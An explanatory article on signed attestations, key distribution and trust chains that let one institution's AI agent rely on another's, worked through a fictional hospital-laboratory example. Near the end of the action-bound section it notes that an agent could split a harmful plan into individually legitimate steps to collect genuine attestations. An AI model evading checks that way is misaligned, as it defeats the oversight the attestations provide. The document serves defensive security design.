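# Signed attestations as a basis for trust between AI agents of different institutions

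## What is an attestation between AI agents, and why would institutions need one?

An attestation is a signed statement that a named subject has a stated property, within a stated scope and for a stated period. Institutions have long exchanged such statements about people and companies, mostly on paper. Here the subject is usually an AI agent, which is software that interprets a goal, plans and acts, often by calling tools or other agents. Such software is typically built on a large language model. When one institution's agent passes work to another's, the first institution has to decide whether to rely on software it did not build and usually cannot inspect. Attestations are one kind of evidence for that decision.

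An invented example shows the parts. A hospital runs an agent that follows up blood tests. An abnormal blood count comes in, and the agent's next step is to send it to an outside laboratory, whose own agent will analyse it and return an interpretation. The hospital has never examined the laboratory's agent, but three other parties know something about it. An accreditation body has tested how well it interprets blood counts. A security auditor has gone through its configuration, meaning which model it runs on, which tools it can call and where it stores data. The laboratory knows whether it has authorised this agent to take work from outside. Each of them puts what it knows into an attestation:

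| Attester | Claim about the laboratory's agent | Scope and period |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | It interprets blood counts to the body's published standard | Adult patients; twelve months |
| Security auditor | In the configuration examined, it cannot send patient data outside the laboratory | Configuration 4.2; ninety days |
| Laboratory | It may read results from partner hospitals and return interpretations | Named hospitals; thirty days |

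The attester is the party that signs an attestation and so vouches for its content. A claim is one checkable assertion in an attestation, which can hold several. The subject is whatever the claim is about. Here it is the agent, but the accreditation body could instead vouch for the laboratory as a whole. The verifier is the institution that checks the attestations and decides whether to rely on them, in this case the hospital.

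Unlike the other witnesses, the laboratory has a stake in the work. That would be a serious objection if it were attesting to an agent's competence, but it matters less for authority, because the laboratory grants that authority itself and no outsider could know better what it granted.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

To sign attestations, an attester generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to anyone who wants it. The accreditation body's software computes a hash of the attestation, a short value (256 bits in the common SHA-256 method) that is quite different if even one character of the text changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The hospital's software computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If someone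 has changed "adult patients" to "all patients" on the way, the hash differs and the check fails. Without the private key, nobody has a practical way to make a new signature that would pass.

In practice, two programs may write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, and so produce different hashes for the same content. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025 for messages between agents, addresses this problem. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, both sides put the text into a standard form, with set rules for order and spacing, before they compute the hash.

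Checking a signature doesn't establish whose public key the hospital is using. An impostor can generate a key pair in a moment, put the accreditation body's name on an attestation and sign it. The hospital therefore obtains the body's public key beforehand, through a channel it already trusts, and stores it as a pinned key, which no later message can replace. A hospital that deals with many attesters may prefer a registry, a service that publishes a signed list of attesters or agents with their keys and status, but the hospital then needs some reason to trust the registry's key.

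The hospital, the laboratory and other institutions form a federation when their agents work together under agreed rules without a common owner. No member can order another to accept an agent, so each verifier keeps its own composition policy, the rule by which it turns several attestations into one decision. The hospital's policy might be to send adult blood counts to an agent only if all three attestations are unexpired and each verifies under the key pinned for that kind of claim. An agent with a valid accreditation and a clean audit would then receive no blood counts if the laboratory's authorisation had expired the day before. The verifier must also act on the decision. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, points out that a verifier which only logs attestations where nobody looks has no effect on security.

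### What a valid signature establishes

When the signature is valid under the pinned key, the hospital knows that someone holding the accreditation body's private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. The text could still be false, because the body may have tested carelessly or tested an earlier version of the agent. Even if the text accurately reports last spring's test results, the agent may still misread tonight's blood count.

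Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, separate six questions that are easy to run together. A signature helps with authenticity (did the purported issuer make this statement?) and integrity (has it changed since?). It leaves four others open, which in the hospital's case look like this:

- Do both sides mean the same thing by the fields? The accreditation body may count patients as adults from sixteen and the hospital from eighteen.
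- Does the hospital's own policy accept this attestation, for this purpose and at this time?
- Is the evidence sufficient for the decision at hand? What suffices for a routine count may be too little for suspected leukaemia.
- What legal effect does the statement have? Law and contract settle that.

Li and Xia also describe "evidence laundering", in which an attacker who controls the laboratory's system makes it issue well-formed, correctly signed records of events that never happened, or leave out the one record that would have raised a doubt. The signature then makes a false account look credible. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but this point hardly needs one, since computing a hash doesn't involve checking what happened in the laboratory.

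They propose requiring some basis for trust beyond the producer's own signature, in proportion to what is at stake. This could be evidence from an independent source, a working way to challenge a record, or an assurance that states what someone examined and under which assumptions. This is why the accreditation body and the auditor are involved. Both can still be wrong, and a correctly signed false claim remains the hardest case for the method.

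### Two meanings of the word

Computer security often uses "attestation" in a different sense, for a machine's signed report about the software it is running. In the Trusted Computing Group's description, a device has a built-in unique key pair and a certificate from its vendor. The device signs claims about its state, and a verifier compares them with a policy. The laboratory's server could use this method to report the hash of the agent software it has loaded.

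Such reports are meant to close a real gap. A machine that an attacker has taken over still has its keys and passwords, and so, as the IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) notes, it can keep both its network access and the trust of its peers. (The IETF is the body that develops the internet's technical standards.)

The hospital needs both kinds of attestation. A reported hash is useful to the hospital only once someone has examined the software it identifies. The Trusted Computing Group likewise holds that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. But the auditor's attestation describes only what the auditor saw on the day of the visit. With both attestations, the hospital has the auditor's word that software with a certain hash keeps patient data inside the laboratory, and the server's report that it is running software with that hash tonight.

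The vocabulary is a trap, however. The usual reference for machine reports is RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. People often call it the remote attestation standard, though the IETF published it as an informational document. Its "Attester" is the machine that reports on itself, which is to say the subject. Birkholz and colleagues explain one of their arrangements by comparison with a passport, and the same comparison shows how the words shift:

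| At the border | Word in RFC 9334 | Word in the hospital example | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Attester | Subject | The laboratory's agent |
| Passport agency | Verifier | Attester | The accreditation body |
| Passport | Attestation Result | Attestation | The statement of competence |
| Immigration desk | Relying Party | Verifier | The hospital |

RFC 9334 also defines an Endorser, typically a manufacturer that vouches for a device's ability to report accurately on itself. An Endorser is also close to what the hospital means by an attester.

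### Why the agents' own messages are not enough

Agent protocols let the hospital's agent ask the laboratory's agent what it can do. In A2A, each agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The laboratory writes its own agent's card, and the hospital cannot inspect the agent to check it, because under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and need not reveal their plans or tools.

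The laboratory has good reason to sign the card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, points out that a client fetches the card before any trust exists, so anyone who can swap the card can redirect the client's calls to another host. A signature guards against this if the client checks it against a key it has reason to trust. Signing and verification are both voluntary; according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which consulted the specification in November 2026, A2A permits signed cards and recommends that clients verify any signatures they find. But the laboratory is signing its own description of its agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, stress that a legitimate and correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what an agent can do.

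They also probed 36.1 million internet domains for publicly available cards and found 310 valid ones. Two annotators read them all and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. One live card listed an accuracy of 94.7 per cent with nothing to support the figure. These numbers are weak evidence either way. The probe would miss cards that operators distribute through registries or by private arrangement, and the annotators judged only the wording, so a card they marked benign may belong to an agent that does its job badly.

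Several proposals try to add outside evidence to the self-description. *Pramana* (2026), an extension for agent protocols, treats a capability as weakly grounded when the agent is the source and as strongly grounded when a third party has probed it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) would add optional descriptive fields beside each advertised skill, and a caller who finds none would be cautious by default. The attestations would go into a separate log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and any caller could look up an agent's history there. The paper reports no measurements from a live system. In the *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), an organisation issues signed, expiring tokens that bind an agent to a list of capabilities. That organisation also runs the agents or delegates this to others, so its token resembles the laboratory's statement of authority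 more than the accreditation body's verdict on competence.

When the laboratory's agent logs in, the hospital learns which agent it is dealing with, but not whether that agent can read a blood count. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, a new standards effort built around this difference (ITU, 2026). The ITU explained that identity systems establish who is acting, while trustworthiness determines whether that actor is reliable. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, identity covers which agent started a transaction, which organisation deployed it and whom it represents, while trustworthiness concerns whether it will stay within approved bounds.

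According to the ITU group's terms of reference, knowing an entity's identity is not enough. The core question extends to "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". The terms also state that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across organisational and jurisdictional boundaries. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for November 2026, so the group has yet to produce its frameworks.

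Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system. The accreditation body's attestation is evidence about the other system's trustworthiness, and the hospital still decides whether to trust that system.

The laboratory also needs to know that the hospital's agent has permission to disclose this patient's result and to order paid work. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that an A2A task request carries a message and login credentials, but no verifiable reference to the rules the requesting agent acts under. Li and Xia describe a similar case, in which a company's agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees an authenticated request, but not the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a tool changed the task along the way. The company can produce a log, but the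 company controls that log, and its account of events is what is in question.

Attestations are less necessary within a single institution. A hospital that passes work between two of its own agents sets the policy, holds the keys and keeps the records, and Li and Xia accept that local controls are enough for a decision of that kind. Two institutions that know each other well might also manage with a contract and a mutual inspection, but this becomes impractical as more institutions take part. If fifty hospitals each examined the agents of forty laboratories, they would carry out 2,000 examinations; an accreditation body that all of them accept could do it in forty. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same argument for software audits, where one vetted audit can serve every customer of a cloud provider. However, errors spread in the same way. If the body accredits an agent that misreads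 blood counts, all fifty hospitals receive the same wrong assurance with a valid signature.

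## How is a single attestation checked, and what can it claim?

Of the three attestations about the laboratory's agent, the laboratory's own statement of authority is the most useful to write out in full because it uses nearly every field. The values are fictional.

| Field | Value | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The laboratory | The hospital doesn't know whose key to use, or whether this party may make such a claim |
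| Subject | The blood-count agent, identified by the agent's own public key | Another agent presents the statement as its own |
| Claim | May read results and return interpretations | Someone uses the statement to justify a different act, such as ordering a repeat test |
| Scope | Blood counts from the named partner hospitals | The permission stretches to genetic tests or to other senders |
| Audience | This hospital | Someone with a copy presents it to another institution |
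| Issued | 1 October 2026 | The hospital cannot tell an older statement from the one that replaced it |
| Expires | 31 October 2026 | A permission that the laboratory has dropped stays usable for years |
| Number used once | A random number of 128 bits | Someone replays a statement meant for one occasion |
| Key identifier | The laboratory's second signing key of 2026 | The hospital tries the wrong key after the laboratory has changed keys |
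| Signature | Computed over the fields above | Anyone can edit the rest |

The hospital will see this statement many times in thirty days and cannot reject it on the second showing, so the number used once only identifies the statement, for instance in a notice of revocation. When an attestation is valid for a single occasion, the number lets the verifier detect reuse, but the verifier has to remember which numbers it has seen. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a design for signed records of what agents produce. Its prototype recognises a number from an earlier session only if its caller supplies a lasting store of used numbers.

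A copied attestation is identical to the original, so the hospital must also make the agent prove that it is the one named in the subject field. Typically the hospital sends a fresh random number, and the agent signs it with the private key that matches the public key in that field.

### The check, step by step

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, a receiver must validate any software attestation that the parties' trust agreement requires. For the laboratory's statement, the hospital's software could proceed like this:

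1. Parse the text. Stop if it is malformed, if a field appears twice or if it contains a field the software doesn't know.
2. Find the pinned key. Look in the hospital's own store for the key filed under this issuer and key identifier, and confirm that the hospital accepted it for statements of authority. A key enclosed with the message counts for nothing.
3. Rebuild the signed text. Take out the signature, put the remaining fields into standard form, compute the hash and verify the signature.
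4. Check the dates. The current time must fall between issue and expiry, and neither the key nor the attestation may have been revoked.
5. Check that the audience field names this hospital.
6. Make the agent prove that it holds the key in the subject field.
7. If the attestation is for one occasion, check that its number is the expected one and has not come up before.
8. Compare the claim and scope with the requested action, here reading tonight's blood count from this hospital.

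Any failure ends the check. An attestation that passes goes to the hospital's composition policy, which may demand others beside it.

Sometimes the hospital can't complete a step, such as step 4 when the service that lists revocations is down. Li and Xia therefore allow a check to end in one of four ways: the verifier relies on the claim, rejects it, marks it uncertain, or passes it to a dispute procedure the parties named beforehand. They also want the parties to agree in advance whether an outage means refusal, a hold, or limited operation for a set time.

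An inspector who reviews tonight's blood count next March will find that the attestation has expired. The inspector needs to know whether it was valid when the agent read the result, so Li and Xia require its status at the time of the event as well as at inspection.

### What exactly gets signed

Step 3 works only if both sides use the same standard form, because a program along the way may have reformatted the laboratory's statement. Without a shared form, the hospital would then reject an honest statement.

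Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *RFC 8785* defines a standard form for JSON, a text format common in agent protocols. Software that follows it removes the spaces between elements and sorts the fields by name at every level of nesting, but keeps lists in their original order. It writes each number in one fixed way, so that 1E30 becomes 1e+30 and 4.50 becomes 4.5, and encodes the resulting text as UTF-8 bytes. No object may contain the same field name twice. Without that ban, one program might read the first of two scope fields when it checks the signature while another reads the second when it decides what to allow.

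The form represents numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot hold every long integer exactly. Software that simply reads and rewrites the order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 produces the same output for both, so a signature over one is also valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings.

A signer can avoid these rules by converting the whole text into a plain string of letters and digits and signing that, as the older JSON Web Signature format does. Systems that pass the string along then have no reason to rearrange it, but people can no longer read the attestation directly in a log. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signed responses from language-model services, uses the standard form from RFC 8785. *ZeroGate* (2026), which signs approvals for single agent actions, has its own rules for sorting and writing fields, and its description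 cautions that they are not a demonstrated standard across programming languages. Private rules are good enough where one team writes both the signing and the checking software, but a hospital and an outside laboratory are unlikely to share such a team.

An attacker can change whatever the signature doesn't cover without invalidating it. Suppose the laboratory's software signs the issuer, subject, claim and scope, then adds the expiry date afterwards. Someone with a copy of the October statement changes the expiry year from 2026 to 2036. The signed part hasn't changed, so step 3 succeeds, and step 4 uses the false date. The hospital therefore keeps honouring a permission that the laboratory thinks has lapsed.

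*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for deciding which tool servers an agent may use, avoids this by having the signature cover every other field and allowing no extra ones. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which protects a model's responses against tampering by the services that relay them, signs only the session, the turn, a hash of the request and a hash of the tool calls in the response, leaving out prose and usage data. It argues that a wider signature would reject honest responses after harmless reformatting, while a narrower one would let relays alter fields that change what the agent does. An attestation is short and nobody needs to reformat it, so there is little reason to leave anything unsigned. The key identifier is a safe exception, because changing it only makes the hospital use the wrong key, and the check fails.

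A valid signature can also be misused for a purpose it was not made for. If the laboratory signs both test reports and authorisations with one key, an attacker may look for a report that a poorly written program would accept as an authorisation. *AEX* adds a short label stating the purpose to the start of the text before hashing or signing it, so a signature over a request cannot pass for one over a response.

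### Five things a claim can be about

Step 8 and the choice of attester in step 2 both depend on what the claim is about. Li and Xia's reference model, published in September 2026, covers the evidence one institution needs about another's delegated actions. It specifies who should issue each kind of record and how a verifier should check it. The table applies the model to the hospital.

| What the claim is about | Example | Who issues it | What the verifier checks |
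|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is the laboratory's blood-count agent | An issuer the verifier accepts for identities | Whether its own rules on issuers, status and assurance recognise the agent |
| Capability | The agent interprets adult blood counts to the published standard | A qualified assessor | The assessor's qualification, what it examined and how, the period and the stated limits |
| Authority | The agent may read this hospital's results | Whoever delegated the task, or another recognised authority | The chain of delegation, audience, scope, time, constraints and revocation |
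| Policy decision | The hospital's software allowed request 5512 under version 8 of its rules | The system that applies the named policy | Whether the decision belongs to this request and cites the policy version then in force |
| Executed action | The agent read result 5512 at 21:14 and returned an interpretation | The agent's runtime, the provider of the data, or an independent observer | The link to the decision, the order of events, signs of replay, and what the record was able to capture |

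The first two rows fit less closely than the others. Identity is the first of twelve concerns Li and Xia list, but it has no attestation type of its own; instead, the subject is a field in every attestation. Capability has no type either. The closest is their assurance attestation, but they treat a model's capability as a separate question unless someone issues a specific statement about it. This gap matters to the hospital because the statement it cares about most is the accreditation body's verdict on blood counts.

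The model's strongest part is how it connects records. Authority must be granted for the specific action and cannot be inferred from identity. The decision must refer to the delegation it relied on, and the enforcement record must refer to the decision. If the agent read a result that no decision allowed, the missing reference is visible in the records.

All these records point to a manifest, a fixed description of the task, the parties and the purpose of relying on the evidence. A correction creates a new version of the manifest and leaves the old one in place. Issuers add records but cannot overwrite each other's. If the laboratory's runtime reports that it blocked an access and the hospital's database shows that the access took place, both records remain available to whoever has to resolve the conflict.

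For one call from an agent to another organisation's tool, Li and Xia ask for five signed records: a manifest, an authority attestation, a policy decision from each side and an execution record from the provider. Any records of revocation or dispute would be additional. They don't measure the overhead. This much record-keeping seems proportionate for a disputed payment, but less so for every routine blood count.

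### Stating what an output rests on

A hospital could hold sound attestations of all five kinds and still not know what tonight's interpretation is based on. Pramana, the protocol extension mentioned earlier, deals with that question. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes that an agent state the ground of each consequential claim in its output and attach what another party needs to check it. There are four grounds, each with its own check:

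- Measurement, as in "haemoglobin is 82 grams per litre". The verifier fetches the source record and compares the value.
- Inference, as in "the patient is anaemic". The verifier applies the named rule to the stated premises again.
- Analogy, as in "this count resembles reference case 14". The verifier recomputes the similarity.
- Citation, as in "the guideline advises referral". The verifier fetches the source and confirms that the quoted passage is there.

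The result of a check is verified, rejected or unverifiable. When an agent cites a source, it also records a hash of the source as it found it, and the verifier must reject the claim if the source no longer matches the hash. Even correcting a misprint in a cited guideline would cause a rejection.

An agent's assurance that its own output is correct is weak evidence. Pramana makes the statement useful by having the verifier check the source, so the hospital depends less on the laboratory's agent and more on the laboratory's records. The check doesn't help if the records are false, and Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol doesn't stop an adversary from fabricating content at an address it controls.

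For measurements and citations, anyone who repeats the check on the same source gets the same result. This is true of inferences only if a predictable program, such as a rule engine or theorem prover, checks them. If a language model checks them, a second run may give a different verdict even with randomness set to zero, and the auditor gets a record of the model's prompt and answer. Analogies have the same weakness, and if the agent recorded no similarity score, "verified" means only that the computation ran. Interpreting a blood count is mostly inference, so the guarantee of a repeatable result is weakest where the hospital most needs it, unless the laboratory's rules are explicit enough for ordinary software to apply.

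Kadaboina's pilot did not test any of this. It tested the method that Pramana is meant to replace, in which language models review another model's output. Kadaboina took 100 programming problems with reference solutions from two public collections, 40 from HumanEval and 60 from MBPP, and had a program put a small bug into a copy of each solution. Groups of three reviewers then judged the clean and buggy versions, in a pilot that made 2,275 reviewer calls in all. By majority vote:

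| Reviewers | Buggy solutions caught | Clean solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, three times | 98% | 51% |
| Three Anthropic models of different sizes | 98% | 27% |
| Three models from different companies | 98% | 47% |

The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the collection, with the three Anthropic models flagging 5 per cent of the clean HumanEval solutions and 42 per cent of the clean MBPP ones. Some of the MBPP flags were correct, because MBPP's reference solutions contain defects that its tests miss but the reviewers noticed. But Kadaboina had also chosen the reviewers' prompts using problems that reappeared in the main run, and only one person judged the disputed cases, so the pilot does not establish how much each factor contributed. It also does not show that reviewers from different companies do worse together, because the groups differed in the strength of their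 models.

A reviewer's false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the reference answers are. That is a reason for caution about model reviewers, at least in programming, but it isn't evidence that Pramana's records would catch a misread blood count. Kadaboina says the pilot doesn't validate the protocol. The direct support is narrower and comes from an exhaustive search through small models of the protocol, which covered 38,563 states and found no violations of the protocol's rules, and from 84 tests that the software passes. The worked insurance example uses simulated record stores instead of real ones.

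### Standing attestations

The laboratory's thirty-day statement is a standing attestation, which the agent can show repeatedly until the statement expires. The *Agent Identity URI Scheme* uses such tokens. Each lists the issuer, the agent's full name, issue and expiry times, capabilities and, optionally, an audience. A verifier that already has the issuer's key can check a token without contacting the issuer. In the paper's example, a company gives its invoice-approval agent a thirty-day token, and the agent fetches the next one on day 25 to avoid a gap.

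The scheme writes capabilities as paths that run from general to specific, so step 8 is a mechanical check. A claim *c* covers a requested path *p* if *p* equals *c* or begins with *c* followed by a slash. A token for "workflow/approval" covers "workflow/approval/invoice". It doesn't cover "workflow", which is broader, or "workflow/approvals", which a program would wrongly accept if it compared only the opening letters. NIST similarly bans wildcards such as "*.example.com" in the names of parties, because they admit machines that nobody registered.

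The path is also part of the agent's name, and a token may claim only that path or something below it, so no agent can hold a broad grant issued for a whole fleet. The drawback is that each agent needs its own token, and an agent that moves to a different path becomes a new agent with a new name. An auditor then needs a separate record from the issuer to connect the two.

A token's audience field names the only verifier that may accept it, which makes a copy useless elsewhere. Without the field, any verifier may accept the token, which is more convenient but less secure. The paper recommends naming an audience for financial approvals, contracts and sensitive data, and leaving it out for public or low-risk services, where it would mostly be an inconvenience. With fifty partner hospitals and thirty-day tokens, the laboratory would issue about 600 tokens a year per agent with the field and about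 twelve without it. Issuing 600 is little work for a computer, and patient data is sensitive, so the paper's recommendation here would be to name an audience.

The scheme makes the field optional, but a December 2025 NIST draft recommends requiring explicit audience and scope restrictions in tokens to limit the damage from a compromised key. These restrictions don't help by themselves when a thief has the signing key, because the thief can write in any audience. The draft also recommends limiting what each signing key is trusted for, which does restrict the thief.

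A token's audience field limits where the token works, but anyone with a copy can present it there. The scheme's nine verification steps include checks of the signature, expiry, issuer, agent name, capabilities and audience. None of the steps requires the agent to prove that it is the one named, and the token contains no key that would let it do so. Copies are easy to get because each agent's entry in the scheme's discovery network includes its token. A hospital using the scheme would have to identify the connecting agent by some other means, such as the connection's login.

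### Attestations bound to one action

Some facts can change within thirty days. A patient's medication may change this afternoon, and yesterday's clearance for one prescription is not evidence that today's should be cleared. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which every attestation applies to one declared action. The system follows the way institutions handle a controlled-drug prescription, where several independent bodies must confirm that the conditions hold but nobody inspects the physician's reasoning.

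In his clinical example, an AI agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled drug, which it has no power to prescribe. It declares its intended action to a central service, the hub, which returns a random intent identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent then queries three independent sources: the patient-records system, a service that checks drug interactions, and one that confirms the prescriber's licence. Each source checks its own condition and signs a single statement containing its name, the intent identifier, an expiry time and its finding. The agent sends the signed statements to the hub.

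The hub refuses requests by default. It verifies each signature under a key registered in advance, then checks that every required attestation is present, has not expired and contains the identifier issued for this request. If every check passes, it combines the findings and applies its written policy. If the policy allows the prescription, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a token valid only for that purpose, and it logs the decision with the evidence.

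An agent can't reuse yesterday's interaction clearance, because it contains yesterday's intent identifier. Replacing the identifier invalidates the signature, and the agent can't create a new signature without the interaction service's key. The intent identifier therefore serves as the number used once, and the hub doesn't need every source to store old numbers.

In the published example, however, the interaction service signs that the check cleared and that the drug is a controlled substance without naming the patient or the drug. The identifier links this finding to a request at the hub but doesn't show that the service examined the same prescription. If the service takes the patient and drug details from the agent, a faulty or hostile agent could have one drug checked and prescribe another under the same identifier. Adding a hash of the patient, drug and dose to the signed text would close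 this gap. *ZeroGate* similarly ties each operation identifier to a hash of the request and rejects the identifier if it comes back with a different hash.

The hub should also mark an identifier as used once the action is complete. The checks Salfeld-Nebgen lists don't include this step, and without it the same bundle of evidence could support a second, identical prescription until the attestations expire.

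Binding evidence to an action takes time and requires every source to be reachable at that moment. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this may be too demanding for routine work. The hospital would probably use both reusable and single-use attestations. The accreditation body's verdict on the agent's competence can stand for months, because the body won't retest the agent before every blood count. Permission to disclose this patient's result to this laboratory is better suited to a single-use attestation.

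Fresh evidence can still go out of date between the check and the action. A licensing body may revoke a licence a minute after confirming it, and the expiry time only limits how long the hub accepts the confirmation. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short validity periods for facts that can change suddenly, or a second check just before the action. He also concedes that the hub cannot verify whether the declared action is what the human in charge wanted. An agent that breaks a harmful plan into steps, each legitimate on its own, could collect genuine attestations for every one of them.

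## How does an institution know which keys to trust?

If the hospital stores an impostor's key under the accreditation body's name, every forgery the impostor signs will pass the check. The hospital therefore has to get the right key from the start and find out when that key changes.

### Pin, registry or chain

In a federation of fifty institutions, each may need to check statements from any of the others. The institutions could distribute their keys in three ways.

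Under mutual pinning, the hospital obtains each attester's public key directly, for instance in a contract annex. It then checks statements against the keys it has stored, without involving a third party.

With a registry, the hospital pins only the registry's key. It downloads the registry's signed list, verifies the signature, checks that the list is current and reads the laboratory's key from it. It then uses that key to verify the laboratory's statement.

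With a chain, the hospital pins a trust anchor's key, such as that of a national health authority. The authority signs statements about regional associations' keys, and each association signs statements about its members' keys. The hospital collects the statements between the laboratory and the authority and verifies each one with the key given in the statement above it. The table assumes five associations with ten members each.

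| Arrangement | Keys pinned across the federation | Updates when one member changes its key | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pinning | 50 × 49 = 2,450 | 49, one at each partner | With a member's key, sign as that member |
| Registry | 50 | 1, at the registry | With the registry's key, put a false key under any member's name |
| Chain | 50 | 1, at the member's association | With the authority's key, the same as for a registry; with an association's key, impersonate its ten members, if the authority limits the names it can vouch for |

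If each of the fifty institutions replaced its key once a year, mutual pinning would require 2,450 updates a year, about 47 a week, and any of them could store the wrong key. A registry avoids nearly all of these updates. But a compromised registry would affect all fifty institutions at once, and when the registry changes its own key, all fifty have to update their pinned copy.

The hospital could combine these arrangements by pinning the accreditation body's key, since every decision about blood counts depends on it, and reading the laboratories' keys from a registry. This seems a better default than any single arrangement, because direct pinning is practical for a few important keys. It doesn't settle whether an association deserves to vouch for others.

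### A chain in practice: OpenID Federation

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has published a detailed specification for chains of this kind, *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026). According to the specification, research and academic federations have used this type of mechanism for over a decade. The specification works with any application protocol, and SecureAuth, which sells login software, has proposed using it to connect AI agents.

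Every participant has a web address as its name. The basic unit is the entity statement, a signed text that gives an issuer, a subject, the times of issue and expiry, and normally the subject's public keys. A participant publishes one such statement about itself, its configuration, which also names its immediate superiors. Each superior issues statements about the participants directly below it. For the laboratory, the hospital's software would proceed like this:

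1. Fetch the laboratory's configuration from a fixed path at the laboratory's web address. It lists the laboratory's keys and names the regional association as its superior.
2. Fetch the association's configuration, which names the national authority, and then the authority's own.
3. Ask the association for its statement about the laboratory, and the authority for its statement about the association.
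4. Check that no statement has expired and that the issuer of each is the subject of the next.
5. Verify the laboratory's configuration with the key in the association's statement, the association's statement with the key in the authority's statement, and the authority's statement with the authority's key that the hospital stored beforehand.

The hospital trusts the key in the laboratory's configuration only if the association's statement contains the same key. Hedberg and colleagues call the whole sequence a trust chain. They warn that a hostile participant can attack the search for this chain by naming hundreds of invented superiors, since the hospital's software will send a request to each. They advise limiting how many superiors the software looks up.

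#### Limits on what an association can do

A superior can attach limits to its statements, such as a maximum path length, which is the number of intermediaries allowed between the superior and the participant at the end of the chain. Suppose the authority sets this to one, and the association lets a city office enrol the laboratory. The chain then has two intermediaries, the association and the city office, so the hospital must reject it.

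Name limits restrict the web addresses an association can vouch for. If the authority permits only names ending in ".north.example", a thief with the association's key cannot vouch for a laboratory whose address has a different ending. If a name appears on both the permitted and the excluded list, the exclusion wins. Both limits are optional, and an authority that leaves them out exposes the whole federation if its least secure association is compromised. A federation can add further limits, but software that follows the specification ignores any it doesn't recognize, so these protect only members whose software supports them.

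Superiors can also set rules for the technical details that members publish, such as how they log in and which signature methods they support. Hedberg and colleagues call these rules metadata policy. The rules use seven standard operations, which include fixing a value, supplying a default and restricting a value to a given list. The verifier merges the rules from the top down, and an association can tighten the authority's rules but not loosen them.

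In the specification's example, an anchor permits two login methods and an intermediary permits only one of them, so members below the intermediary may use only that one. If the two lists had nothing in common, the chain would be invalid. A different operation trims a member's list to the permitted values, even if this leaves the list empty. The hospital could then have a valid chain to a laboratory that supports none of the permitted methods.

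#### Trust marks

The specification's closest equivalent to the accreditation body's attestation is the trust mark, a signed statement that a participant meets a defined set of requirements. The laboratory would include the mark in its configuration. The hospital would first establish a chain for the issuer and then verify the mark. The owner of a type of mark can authorise someone else to issue it. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, which governments require and private garages often carry out.

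An expiry date is optional for trust marks, and a mark without one does not expire, although the specification recommends a service where verifiers can check whether a mark is still valid. The trust anchor can publish a list of accepted issuers for each type of mark, but if the list for a type is empty, anyone may issue that mark. A federation may also let participants sign marks for themselves. A hospital's policy therefore needs to name the type of mark and the issuers it accepts, because requiring only "a valid trust mark" guarantees very little.

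According to Hedberg and colleagues, the chain shows that two parties belong to the same federation, that nobody has tampered with what they publish about themselves, and that this information follows the federation's rules. They treat confidence in a participant's reliability or conduct as largely outside their scope.

### First acceptance and planned replacement

Every chain ends at a key that the hospital accepted without a chain. The specification leaves this step to "some secure out-of-band way not described in this document". An employee might download the authority's key, compute its hash, and call the authority on a number from an earlier contract to check that the hash matches the authority's own. A phone number from the same website as the key would be useless, because anyone who could replace the key there could also replace the number.

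Hedberg and colleagues recommend that each federation's operator offer a second, independent way to retrieve the anchor's keys. If the two copies differ, the participant fetches both again. If they still differ, there is a security or configuration problem, and the operator should already have told participants what to do in that case.

The *Agent Identity URI Scheme* is simpler. An organisation publishes its keys at a fixed web address, each with a start and end date. Verifiers keep copies and fetch the keys again when a signature fails. This is convenient after an ordinary key change, but it makes trust depend on the organisation's web server. An attacker who controls the server can publish a new key and sign with it. The hospital's first check fails, its software fetches the keys again, and the forgery passes. A thief who has stolen the genuine key is even harder to stop, because the thief's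 signatures verify and nothing triggers another fetch. The key in the paper's example is valid for a full year, so a thief could use it for that long. A hospital using the scheme should therefore also fetch the keys at regular intervals.

For a planned replacement, Hedberg and colleagues have the trust anchor run the old and new keys side by side:

1. Add the new public key to the anchor's configuration, beside the old one.
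2. Keep signing with the old key until all participants have had time to fetch the new one.
3. Start signing with the new key.
4. After a further period, remove the old key.

If participants may keep a copy of the configuration for a day, the second step must last at least a day. The length of the last step depends on what the old key has signed. The accreditation body's attestations are valid for twelve months, so if it followed the same procedure, it would have to keep its old public key available for a year after the switch or reissue every attestation under the new key.

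### Theft and revocation

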